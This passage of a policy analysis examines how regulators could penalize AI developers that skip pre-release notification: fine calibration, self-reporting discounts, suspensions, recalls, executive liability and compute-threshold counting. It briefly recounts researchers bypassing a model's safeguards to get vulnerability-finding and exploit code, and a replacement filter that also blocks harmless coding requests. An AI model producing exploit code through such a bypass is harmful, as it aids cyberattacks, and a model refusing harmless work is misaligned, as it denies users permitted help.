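Each week of delay costs the developer $7.5 million, while keeping $150 million for another week earns it about $0.3 million in interest at 10% a year. The example developer would pay $262.5 million if it filed 150 days after release, which is still better for it than staying silent. If the discount kept falling below 60%, a developer that had waited too long would never file. Adding interest after week 15 gives developers that are already late a small reason to file sooner.

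A discount on a daily penalty should also exclude the developer's gain from releasing early. At $5 million a day, a 60% discount on the whole sum would let a developer file on release day, 30 days late, and pay $60 million for a head start worth $150 million. If the regulator charges the $150 million in full and discounts only the rest by 60%, the early release brings no profit. Filing before day 135 then costs less than staying silent for 180 days. Without a discount, the developer would have to file before day 72 to save money. After day 135, a developer needs a bigger discount or a cap on what it owes to have a financial reason to file.

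To deal with trivial reports, Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several violations of different seriousness. The authority doesn't need to check people who admit the worst violation, but it has to check some of those who admit a lesser one. Suppose a developer pays $150 million for admitting a late notice and $400 million for admitting that it also hid a failed safety test, and that the maximum for lying is $1 billion. The regulator must investigate 29% of the developers that admit only the late notice, which is (400 − 150) / (1,000 − 150). A developer that hides the failed test then pays $150 million plus a 29% chance of another $850 million, which averages $400 million, the same as telling the whole truth. For the same reason, an AI regulator shouldn't promise fewer inspections to developers that come forward. Companies asked the EPA for that promise, and it refused.

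Finally, a developer could skip notice for every model and confess each time to get the discount. The EPA refuses its discount if the same facility has had a similar violation in the past three years, or if another facility with the same owner has had one in the past five. A frontier developer may release several models a year, so under a three-year limit on AI notices, it could get the discount for one late notice but would pay the full fine for the next.

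## What can a regulator do besides fine the company?

Besides fining a developer, regulators can use remedies that range from ordering it to file its notice to taking its model off the market. A fine deters a developer only if the company can pay it, bears the cost itself and has managers who care about the loss. Even a well-set fine cannot replace the review the regulator missed.

### Why a well-set fine can fail

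A judgment-proof company, one that can't pay the full penalty, has no reason to fear the part it can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies this effect with a model of accidents. Shavell (2005) adds that people with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause take too little care and also take up harmful activities too often.

Suppose a start-up gains $30 million by skipping a waiting period and has $40 million in total when any fine is due. With a 40% chance of a penalty, the fine would have to exceed $75 million to deter it. But however large the fine, the start-up can lose at most $40 million, or $16 million on average, so it comes out $14 million ahead.

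Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* considers two options. A law can require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets before it does something risky, or to buy liability insurance. Requiring developers to hold at least $75 million would let the regulator collect the start-up's fine, but it would also keep out some small firms that would have done no harm.

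The largest developers can pay a fine for a missed notice. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, roughly the amount insurers could cover. That is two years of sales for the example developer. A company can therefore be able to pay the fine but unable to pay damages for an accident that the notice might have prevented.

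The fine may not deter managers either. Suppose an executive at the example developer owns 0.1% of the shares and will get a $1 million bonus for launching on schedule. If the company skips notice, her share of the $150 million gain is $150,000, and her share of the expected fine is also $150,000. These cancel, so the bonus gives her a reason to skip notice. The fine would have to be several times as large to outweigh the bonus, unless the board took the bonus back.

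A fine is also a poor remedy once a developer has published its model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt, and that users can bypass its safeguards by training it further.

### An order to file, with release suspended

The simplest remedy is an order to send the missing notice. The waiting period then starts on the day the regulator receives it, and the developer stops selling the model until the period ends. American courts can already order much the same after a missed merger notice.

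Most AI laws don't let a regulator hold up a model's release because the developer failed to notify the regulator. New York's ban on deploying a model without a disclosure statement comes closest among the state laws, but the statement doesn't cover the model itself. The EU has no waiting period that a regulator could restart.

The EU also has no explicit power to order a provider to notify it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, but the notification duty is in Article 52. This gap may matter little in practice, because the Commission can itself classify the model and demand the missing information.

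Customers suffer much of the harm from a suspension, particularly if the model has been on sale for months and they have built products on it. If the regulator issues the order before release, customers only have to wait longer for the model.

### Compulsory evaluation

A regulator that missed its chance to test a model before release can test it afterwards. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API (the connection that customers' software uses) or to the source code. Stan reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft regulation on selecting the experts and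 protecting companies' rights in proceedings over fines.

The model stays on sale during an evaluation, so customers aren't affected, but the work takes up the time of the AI Office's small evaluation unit. A law could make the developer pay for an evaluation that follows a missed notice.

European officials already test some models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news article, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026. The companies seem to have given this access without a formal order, so it is weak evidence of how the power to compel access would work against a developer that had hidden a model.

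### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's sale, or to withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting back or disabling a system that users already have. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply.

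The Commission may demand these measures "where necessary and appropriate". Before demanding that a provider reduce a risk, it must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall. On a plain reading, the Commission could demand that a provider withdraw a model over a missed notice alone, but a court would probably ask whether such a severe measure was proportionate.

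Before demanding anything, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. For example, a developer that filed late could promise to finish a set of safety tests by a certain date.

The Commission does not appear to have recalled any model by December 2026. On 11 September, when a journalist asked what the AI Act could do about several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen reports. The article advises software companies to treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate business risk and to build their products so that they can easily switch to another model.

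### How two models disappeared in June 2026

The United States has withdrawn frontier models from the market, though it used export controls to do it. Anthropic had notified the government and had broken no notification law. The case is still the best evidence of how quickly a regulator can remove a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of these dates, and the legal commentary supplies the others:

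| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few security partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives; Anthropic disables both models |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A lawsuit challenges the order |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
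| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models |

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too. It later reported that even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the code.

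A government can also order a company to suspend access to its models, which can take effect much faster than a fine. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to the R Street Institute, Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 and a second model for all users by midnight, less than seven hours later. By comparison, the European Commission took three years to fine Altice.

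Two things made this speed possible. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence, with no public consultation beforehand. Anthropic also ran the models on servers it controlled, so it could switch them off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The same letter would have achieved little if Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June.

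The order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A company that could check might have kept selling to Americans, so an export control would be an unreliable way to suspend a model that a developer had failed to report.

Anthropic's customers bore much of the harm. The company said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, although Fortune (2026) notes that its less powerful models stayed available. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries also lost cybersecurity capabilities. The order may have influenced competitors too. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and on 8 July it got approval for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created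 a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

### What the June order lacked

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, or say what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government supplied only verbal evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that Commerce could clear up the uncertainty by explaining the threat, the steps needed to reduce it and whether other models might face the same restrictions.

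The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. A hosted model's users see its answers but never its weights, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of the technology by training its own model on enough of the answers. Tech Policy Press describes the same mismatch between the export rules and hosted models, whose weights stay on American servers. Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal framework plausible on its face, and no court appears to have ruled on the question before Commerce lifted the controls.

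Commerce dropped the restrictions after Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the filter stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. The government got much of what a law requiring notice before release would have required, but only from one company and after the release.

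Both Anthropic and its critics think the government should have some power to restrict AI models. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure of any restriction, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government's later framework for frontier models was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

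Suspension rules are easier to write for a missed notice than for a dangerous model. The regulator only has to show that the law required a notice and that none arrived, and the suspension can end 30 days after the developer files one. An order that stops a developer from publishing weights needs extra care in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

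### Audits, compliance officers and extra notice

Some remedies make future violations easier to find without affecting the model. A regulator can order a developer to appoint a compliance officer or let outside auditors check its training records. BIS's settlement with Applied Materials included audits, and Edwards has to report even small purchases in one field of medicine. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer that failed to notify it to report, for five years, every training run above a tenth of the usual threshold.

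These duties cost customers almost nothing. If they raised the chance of catching the example developer's next missed notice from 40% to 80%, a fine half as large would be enough to deter it.

A regulator could order a company that had concealed a model to give outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access. In doing so, both companies have gone some way towards accepting the argument of Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that limits on frontier development can be set in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

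An audit's value depends on the auditor's independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that auditors should not be paid by the developers they check or answer to them. If the regulator chose the auditor and collected the fee from the developer, the auditor would have less reason to please the developer. Audits also increase the risk of leaks by bringing outsiders into the laboratory, which is a serious drawback for a company whose main asset is its model.

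### Penalties on named executives

A regulator can also penalize the people who decide whether to file. The executive with the $1 million bonus would lose money on average by skipping notice if her personal fine were more than $1 million / 0.4 = $2.5 million. That is under 1% of the $375 million fine needed to deter the company.

To penalize an individual, the law first needs to identify who is responsible. On an American merger filing, an officer's signature identifies that person if the notice is false, but there is no signature if the company never files. An AI law could instead require each developer to name in advance the executive responsible for notices.

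Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a broader requirement that every consequential decision have a named person behind it and a record of who objected. They want reviewers to judge whether that person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not only whether things turned out badly. They warn that executives will otherwise behave like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

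Regulators can also fine executives personally. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but he kept his job.

Personal penalties can also work against disclosure. An executive who could be fined $2.5 million if the company admits a missed notice has a reason to argue for silence, even if the company would save money by coming forward. The discount for late filing should therefore cover individuals too. A company may also name a junior employee to take the blame, so the law should require the named person to have the authority to stop a release.

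### Deleting a model

The FTC has made companies delete models that they built with data they should not have had. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial-recognition models trained on users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built on data from children.

Ordering a company to delete its model fits cases where the company could not lawfully have built it, but a developer that missed a notice could have legally trained and sold the same model if it had filed on time. Deletion would destroy a model that cost the example developer $500 million to train, and customers would lose it too. It would not remove copies outside the company's control or other companies' models trained on the deleted model's answers.

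In theory, the threat of deletion would deter developers, because a 40% chance of losing $500 million costs $200 million on average, more than the $150 million gain. But a developer that expected to lose its model would have much more reason to hide it and to lie when asked. A regulator should reserve deletion for models that its review finds too dangerous for anyone to use, whether or not the developer missed a notice.

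### Loss of licences or government contracts

Losing a licence can stop a company from operating. In April 2018 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, because it had lied about disciplining staff after earlier export violations. ZTE soon stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted a compliance team that BIS selected. A similar ban on chip sales to an AI developer would stop its next training run, but would also hurt staff, suppliers and customers who had done nothing wrong.

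Governments can also stop buying from a company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, and the company was still challenging the designation in court in June. The Center for American Progress links the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified work, not to any failure to notify regulators.

Excluding a developer from government contracts is a poor penalty for a missed notice. The loss depends on how much the developer sells to the government, not on what it gained or hid by failing to notify. A developer that sells only to consumers would lose nothing, while excluding a different developer might deprive the government of its best supplier. It makes more sense to set a condition in advance that agencies buy models only from developers whose notices are up to date.

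### Should someone else be allowed to pay the fine?

Some legal systems restrict who may pay a penalty. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribery of foreign officials, bars companies from paying the fines of officers convicted under it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority prohibits insurance against its penalties and bars most firms from paying an employee's fine.

Insurance may not make skipping notice any cheaper for an AI developer if the insurer charges the right price. Suppose a policy covers 80% of the example developer's $375 million fine, or $300 million. If the developer skips notice, the insurer expects to pay 0.4 × $300 million = $120 million, and it would charge that much as a premium if it knew the developer's plans. The developer would also expect to pay $30 million of the fine itself, so skipping notice would still cost it $150 million on average.

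An insurer usually sets the premium before the developer decides whether to notify the regulator, and charges the same either way. Failing to notify then costs the developer only the uninsured $30 million on average, which leaves it $120 million better off.

Shavell's work on compulsory insurance suggests that insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if they can't. An insurer can easily ask for proof of filing for a model it knows about, but it is no better able than the regulator to detect a training run that the developer is hiding.

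Supporters of insurance can fairly argue that it gives insurers a financial reason to inspect developers, and that it ensures accident victims get paid if a developer goes bankrupt. The second argument supports compulsory insurance for damages, but it doesn't apply to fines for missed notices, which compensate nobody. A law can require developers to insure against damages while forbidding them to insure against these fines.

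A ban on reimbursement is harder to justify when a developer gives its lawyers all the facts and they wrongly tell it that no notice is due. The ban would leave the developer paying for their mistake and would make the lawyers less careful. The developer could reasonably recover the penalty from them, but not if it hid the facts, as the government alleged some KKR staff did. It also should not be able to buy a law firm's advance promise to pay whatever happens. A ban limited to insurance, advance promises and knowing violations would cover the worst abuses, though companies could still hide a payment in the price of other work.

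### Restoring the review or punishing its absence

A notification duty is meant to let the regulator examine a model while there is still time to change something. An order to file, a suspension and an evaluation can at least partly achieve that, but a fine three years later can't. In the example, a review 150 days after release could still prevent most of the expected harm. A suspension also gives rivals that obeyed the law a chance to win back customers, whereas a fine goes to the government.

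The objection to only cancelling a developer's head start is that skipping notice remains profitable. If the regulator catches the example developer and suspends sales for 30 days, the developer loses about $150 million at $5 million a day, which cancels its head start. But the regulator catches it only 40% of the time, so the average loss is $60 million, and the developer is on average $90 million better off than if it had obeyed the law.

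A longer suspension could make up the difference, but it would have to last 75 days, 45 more than the review needs. Customers would lose the model for those extra days only so that the company would lose money. With a 30-day suspension and a $225 million fine, the developer would lose the same $375 million. That fine would be 2.25% of turnover, within the EU's 3% limit, while a fine of the full $375 million would exceed it.

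The same combination gives a developer that has missed the deadline a reason to come forward. If it files voluntarily, accepts the 30-day suspension and pays no fine, it loses $150 million. If it stays silent, it has a 40% chance of losing $375 million, which is also $150 million on average. A small surcharge for deliberate silence would make filing cheaper.

Hospitals or power companies may depend on the model by that time, and shutting it off for 30 days could do more harm than the review prevents. In that case, the regulator could let the developer keep selling during the review and charge the developer the $150 million instead. If the developer has already published the weights, a suspension would stop very little, and the main remedies left are financial penalties and closer supervision of its next model.

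## How should honest mistakes and unclear thresholds be treated?

The fines calculated so far are meant for a developer that knows it must notify the regulator and decides not to. A developer can also fail to notify because it miscounted its training compute, or counted it in a way that the regulator later rejects. A large fine does little to prevent such mistakes, and it may lead careful companies to keep their training compute well below the threshold.

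### Why a developer may not know

A developer has to estimate its compute from a plan, before training starts. Erben and colleagues think a company usually knows one to three weeks before its final pretraining run whether it will cross the threshold. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Developers now do much more training after that stage, which they find harder to forecast. One example is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones.

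A common formula for estimating compute undercounts this later training. For pretraining, researchers use 6NT, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and T is the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the model processes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this formula but counts three steps in reinforcement learning: writing the answers, running a reference model over them, and updating the model. The first two each take one forward pass, which uses about a third as much compute as a full training pass, according to *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026). The total is therefore about 2NT + 2NT + 6NT = 10NT.

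Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and learns from 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, which takes 6.6 × 10^24 operations. It then processes 2 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning. Whether it passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 depends on the formula:

| What the developer counts in reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Total | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only (6NT) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
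| Updates and writing the answers (8NT) | 3.2 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| All three steps (10NT) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |

Published papers count training compute in different ways. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) leaves out answers that the developer never used and work lost when a run restarted. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, counts chips instead of tokens and includes 32 extra chips that scored the model's answers. Those chips could perform at most about 1.9 × 10^23 operations in a month, less than 2% of the EU threshold, so whether to count them matters only to a developer very close to the threshold.

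Compute has also become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning and similar methods can greatly improve particular skills with fairly little compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws tied to the scale of pretraining would fit such models badly. He also thought gains from pretraining might be running out. That has not happened, but his point about the laws still stands.

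A developer with a very capable model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP may be unsure whether it has to notify anyone. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires notification for models with "high-impact capabilities", and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The European Commission's online summary of the article mentions capabilities as well as compute. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat compute as the only trigger for now, apart from large modifications of models already classified as having systemic risk.

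### How the European Commission counts compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle many of these questions. As a general rule, a developer counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Counted | Need not be counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other compute that directly updates the model | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one, a method known as distillation |
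| Generating private synthetic data (training material written by a model), including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training every model whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Safety tests, failed experiments and recomputation to save memory |

Under the Commission's method, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100, which can greatly increase the total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for training and 2.5 × 10^24 for generating data, and discards nine tenths of that data. Its total is 1.05 × 10^25 under the Commission's method, but would be 8.25 × 10^24 if it counted only the data it kept.

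The table does not settle how to treat the reference model. A developer may leave out the compute used to train an auxiliary model, but the guidelines do not cover the compute used to run one, which should probably count under the general rule.

Developers can estimate compute by counting either operations or chips. An estimate based on chips must account for the average share of peak speed the chips reach. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, and the developer must record its assumptions. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring its compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total will cross it.

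A regulator can use the 30% margin as a simple test for honest mistakes. If a developer estimated 9.5 × 10^24, a final count of up to 1.235 × 10^25 would be within the margin, but ordinary error would not explain a count of 1.5 × 10^25. Even an honest estimate no longer excuses a developer once its own records show that the model has crossed the threshold, so the margin mainly protects companies that missed the early deadline.

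These guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading.

### A model that the developer thinks is harmless

A sincere belief that a model poses no systemic risk does not excuse a developer for failing to notify, because the developer must make that argument in the notification itself. It must supply evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, such as actual or predicted test scores. Safeguards do not count, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk and not as proof that there is none.

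The developer must meet the safety obligations while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the obligations end when the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A developer that never notified is in a worse position. Once the Commission designates the model, the safety obligations apply from the moment the model met the condition, which may be months earlier. A single counting error can therefore lead to several breaches, including a missing risk assessment.

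### What unclear rules do to careful companies

In a 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that an unclear rule can make companies either too careful or not careful enough. A company may take too little care because it could break the rule and escape punishment. But it may also do more than the law requires, because extra caution lowers its chance of punishment. Companies tend to be too cautious when the uncertainty is small, because a small change in behaviour then greatly reduces the chance of punishment. Larger fines also push companies towards too much caution.

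Suppose a small developer is subject to a hypothetical law with a 10^25 threshold and a 30-day wait before release. It plans a run of 9.5 × 10^24, 5% under the threshold, but the true figure could be up to 20% higher or lower. If every value from 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.14 × 10^25 is equally likely, there is a 37% chance that the law applies.

Waiting 30 days would cost this developer $20 million, and the detection probability is 40%. For a company that knows the law applies, a fine of $20 million / 0.4 = $50 million would cancel the gain. The uncertain developer expects to pay only 0.37 × 0.4 × $50 million, or about $7.4 million. It can also cut its run by 13%, which puts even the top of the range below the threshold. Suppose the weaker model would earn it $10 million less:

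| Fine | Train as planned and stay silent | Notify and wait | Cut the run by 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | **$7.4 million** | $20 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $14.7 million | $20 million | **$10 million** |
| $200 million | $29.5 million | $20 million | **$10 million** |

With a $50 million fine, the developer stays silent even though the law may well apply. Once the fine exceeds about $68 million, it trains a smaller model instead, although the law probably doesn't apply to the larger one. It never notifies the regulator, and raising the fine further won't change that as long as shrinking the training run costs less than notifying and waiting.

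If the error were 60% instead of 20%, the developer would have to cut its run by 35% to be safe, and it would be more likely to go ahead as planned and risk crossing the threshold. If the error were 5%, the planned run could not cross the threshold. Better counting rules would therefore help this developer more than any change in the fine.

It would also help to let developers file a provisional notice when a run might cross the threshold, with the 30-day wait applying only if it did. Using the Commission's 30% margin, the law could require this notice for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, since 30% more than that is 10^25. Some developers would file for models that never reach the threshold, but a one-page form takes very little effort.

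### Strict liability, negligence or intent

Under strict liability, a company pays for a missed notice whatever the reason. American merger law works roughly this way, and good faith affects only the size of the penalty. The regulator doesn't have to prove what anyone knew, and a developer that is unsure has a strong reason to file. But the small developer in the example would pay even if it had counted carefully, so it considers a weaker model.

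A law that penalizes only intentional failures to notify protects every honest company, but it also protects careless ones and gives managers a reason not to ask how much compute a team has used. It is also harder to enforce. If the regulator could prove intent in only half of the cases it would otherwise win, the detection probability for the example developer would fall from 40% to 20%, and the minimum fine would double to $750 million.

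A negligence standard lies between strict liability and a requirement of intent, and the EU AI Act requires at least negligence for a fine. A developer that follows the published counting method and keeps its records faces little risk of a fine, so it has no reason to shrink its model. One that made no estimate, or ignored its own monitoring, can still be fined. However, "negligent" is a vague word, and companies may overspend on lawyers and paperwork to be sure they meet the standard. A safe harbour would reduce this problem. For example, the regulator could promise not to fine a developer whose documented estimate was within 30% of the final count and who filed within two weeks of discovering the difference.

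Different remedies can require different levels of fault. A regulator should be able to order any developer to file a missing notice without proving fault, because the order only requires what the developer already owed. The main fine could require negligence, and the surcharge for deliberate silence could require proof that the developer knew. Exporters already face a similar arrangement, since wilful violations can bring criminal charges as well as civil penalties.

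### Splitting a run to stay under the threshold

Some developers will deliberately stay just below the threshold. The Commission's counting rules already block the simplest ways of doing this. All later work by the developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, so stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, releasing the model and then resuming training does not restart the count. If a developer trains two models with 6 × 10^24 operations each and averages their weights, the total is 1.2 × 10^25.

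Other gaps remain. The developer that used 8 × 10^24 operations for training and 2.5 × 10^24 for generating data could publish the data, which would reduce its total from 1.05 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24. It could also train a parent model with 5 × 10^25 operations, keep that model in-house and sell only a smaller model that learned from it. The parent may need its own notice, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others.

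Two companies could also split the training. If one trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25. The Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, here 3 × 10^24. It appears that neither company would have to notify, unless the second was acting for the first.

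Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of compute gives developers a reason to design around it. American merger law addresses this kind of problem by looking at the substance of a deal, as Edwards found when it split its payment for JC Medical. An AI law could likewise add up all the compute that companies under common control, or working together by agreement, put into one released model. The developer could rebut the total by showing a reason for the split unrelated to the threshold, such as two research teams that started separately. Plans and messages from before the training run would usually be the best evidence.

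Such a rule should not apply to a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 and never trains the model further, because the threshold allows this. A rule about substance is less certain than a numerical threshold, so it brings back some of the trouble that Craswell and Calfee described. The regulator could limit this by ruling in advance on arrangements that developers describe to it, and by fining only companies that acted knowingly.

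### Small and open-weight developers

Fairly small companies can now afford to train a model at the EU threshold. In early 2025 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost at tens of millions of euros, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million. At the lower estimate, the Act's maximum fine of €15 million for small companies is about twice the cost of the training run.

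Under Article 99, which covers AI systems such as hiring or medical software, a small or medium-sized company faces the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage (*Chapter XII*, an online copy of the Act's penalty rules). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) extended this treatment to small mid-caps, which are slightly larger firms, for most of these fines. It did not change Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, so model developers still face the higher of the two figures. A company with €50 million in sales could be fined up to €1.5 million for most breaches under Article 99 and up to €15 million for a missed notice under Article 101.

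The higher ceiling makes sense because a company with low sales can have rich investors and a valuable model. A maximum fine of €1.5 million will not stop such a company from skipping notice if doing so gains it $30 million. The negligence standard protects small developers better, because it spares honest ones without lowering fines for the rest. California and New York instead fine only companies with revenue above $500 million, which would exempt a start-up that had raised billions and sold almost nothing. Another option is to raise the threshold itself. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 in the EU, partly so that the regulator can concentrate on the most advanced models.

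The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not once they are in the systemic-risk class. Companies that modify a published model face a harder problem, because they may not know how much compute went into the original. In that case, the Commission's fallback for a systemic-risk model is a third of the threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If a company uses more compute than that on its modification, the Commission will normally treat it as the provider of a new systemic-risk model, and it must notify. A first breach by a company that didn't realise this is a good case for a warning.

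### Limits in American law

The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing a company for breaking a rule that gave no fair notice of what it required. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of a rule on toxic waste but threw out its $25,000 fine against General Electric, because the company could not have worked out that reading in advance. An American regulator could therefore adopt a strict method of counting reinforcement learning, but it could not fine a developer for failing to use that method before the regulator published it. It also could not use a substance test that appeared nowhere in the law to punish a developer for splitting a training run.

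The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. The closest case is United States v. Bajakajian (1998), which also concerned a failure to report. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in lawful cash without declaring it, and the government sought to keep all of it. He could have taken the money abroad legally if he had filled in the form. The Supreme Court held that taking the whole sum would be grossly disproportionate, noting that his failure to declare it had deprived the government only of information.

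An AI developer would make the same argument about a missed notice. The government could answer that the example developer gained $150 million and prevented a review worth $50 million in expected harm, so a $375 million fine is clearly related to both. A fixed minimum is easier to challenge. At $100,000 a day, as in Senator Warner's bill, a small firm whose honest error lasted a year would owe at least $36.5 million even if it had gained nothing, so judges need the power to go below the minimum. The clause also applies to the states, but the Supreme Court has left open whether it protects companies.

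The right to a jury affects who can impose the fine. In SEC v. Jarkesy, in 2024, the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use an in-house judge to impose civil penalties for fraud, because the defendant was entitled to a jury in federal court. Juries have long heard fraud claims, but they have no such history with missed AI notices. In 1977 the Court had let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, and Jarkesy did not overrule that decision. A new federal AI agency would still face legal risk if it fined developers by itself. Congress could avoid the problem by making the government sue in court, as it does over missed merger notices. A jury would then decide whether the developer broke the law, and the judge could set the amount.

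### Limits in EU law

The European Commission must make its fines effective, proportionate and dissuasive. That would rule out charging every late developer the 3% maximum, or applying a fixed tariff regardless of the facts. The Commission must also hear the company first, so it cannot issue an automatic fine on the day a deadline passes. Illumina's case also shows that no fine can stand if the Commission had no power over the matter.

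Article 101 requires the Commission to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of a model developer's infringement. For AI systems, Article 99 also lists the company's financial gain and whether it reported the breach itself. Article 99 therefore gives clearer legal support for basing a fine on the gain or reducing it for self-reporting. The Commission could probably still consider both factors for model developers as part of proportionality, and its fines would be easier to defend if it published the method first.

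A daily penalty would need new legislation. Article 101 mentions periodic payments in explaining how to set the amount, but it grants only the power to fine. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office charge periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to companies whose AI systems it supervises, for example to force them to answer questions. For the example developer, the maximum would be about $1.4 million a day, well below the $5 million a day it gains from an early release.

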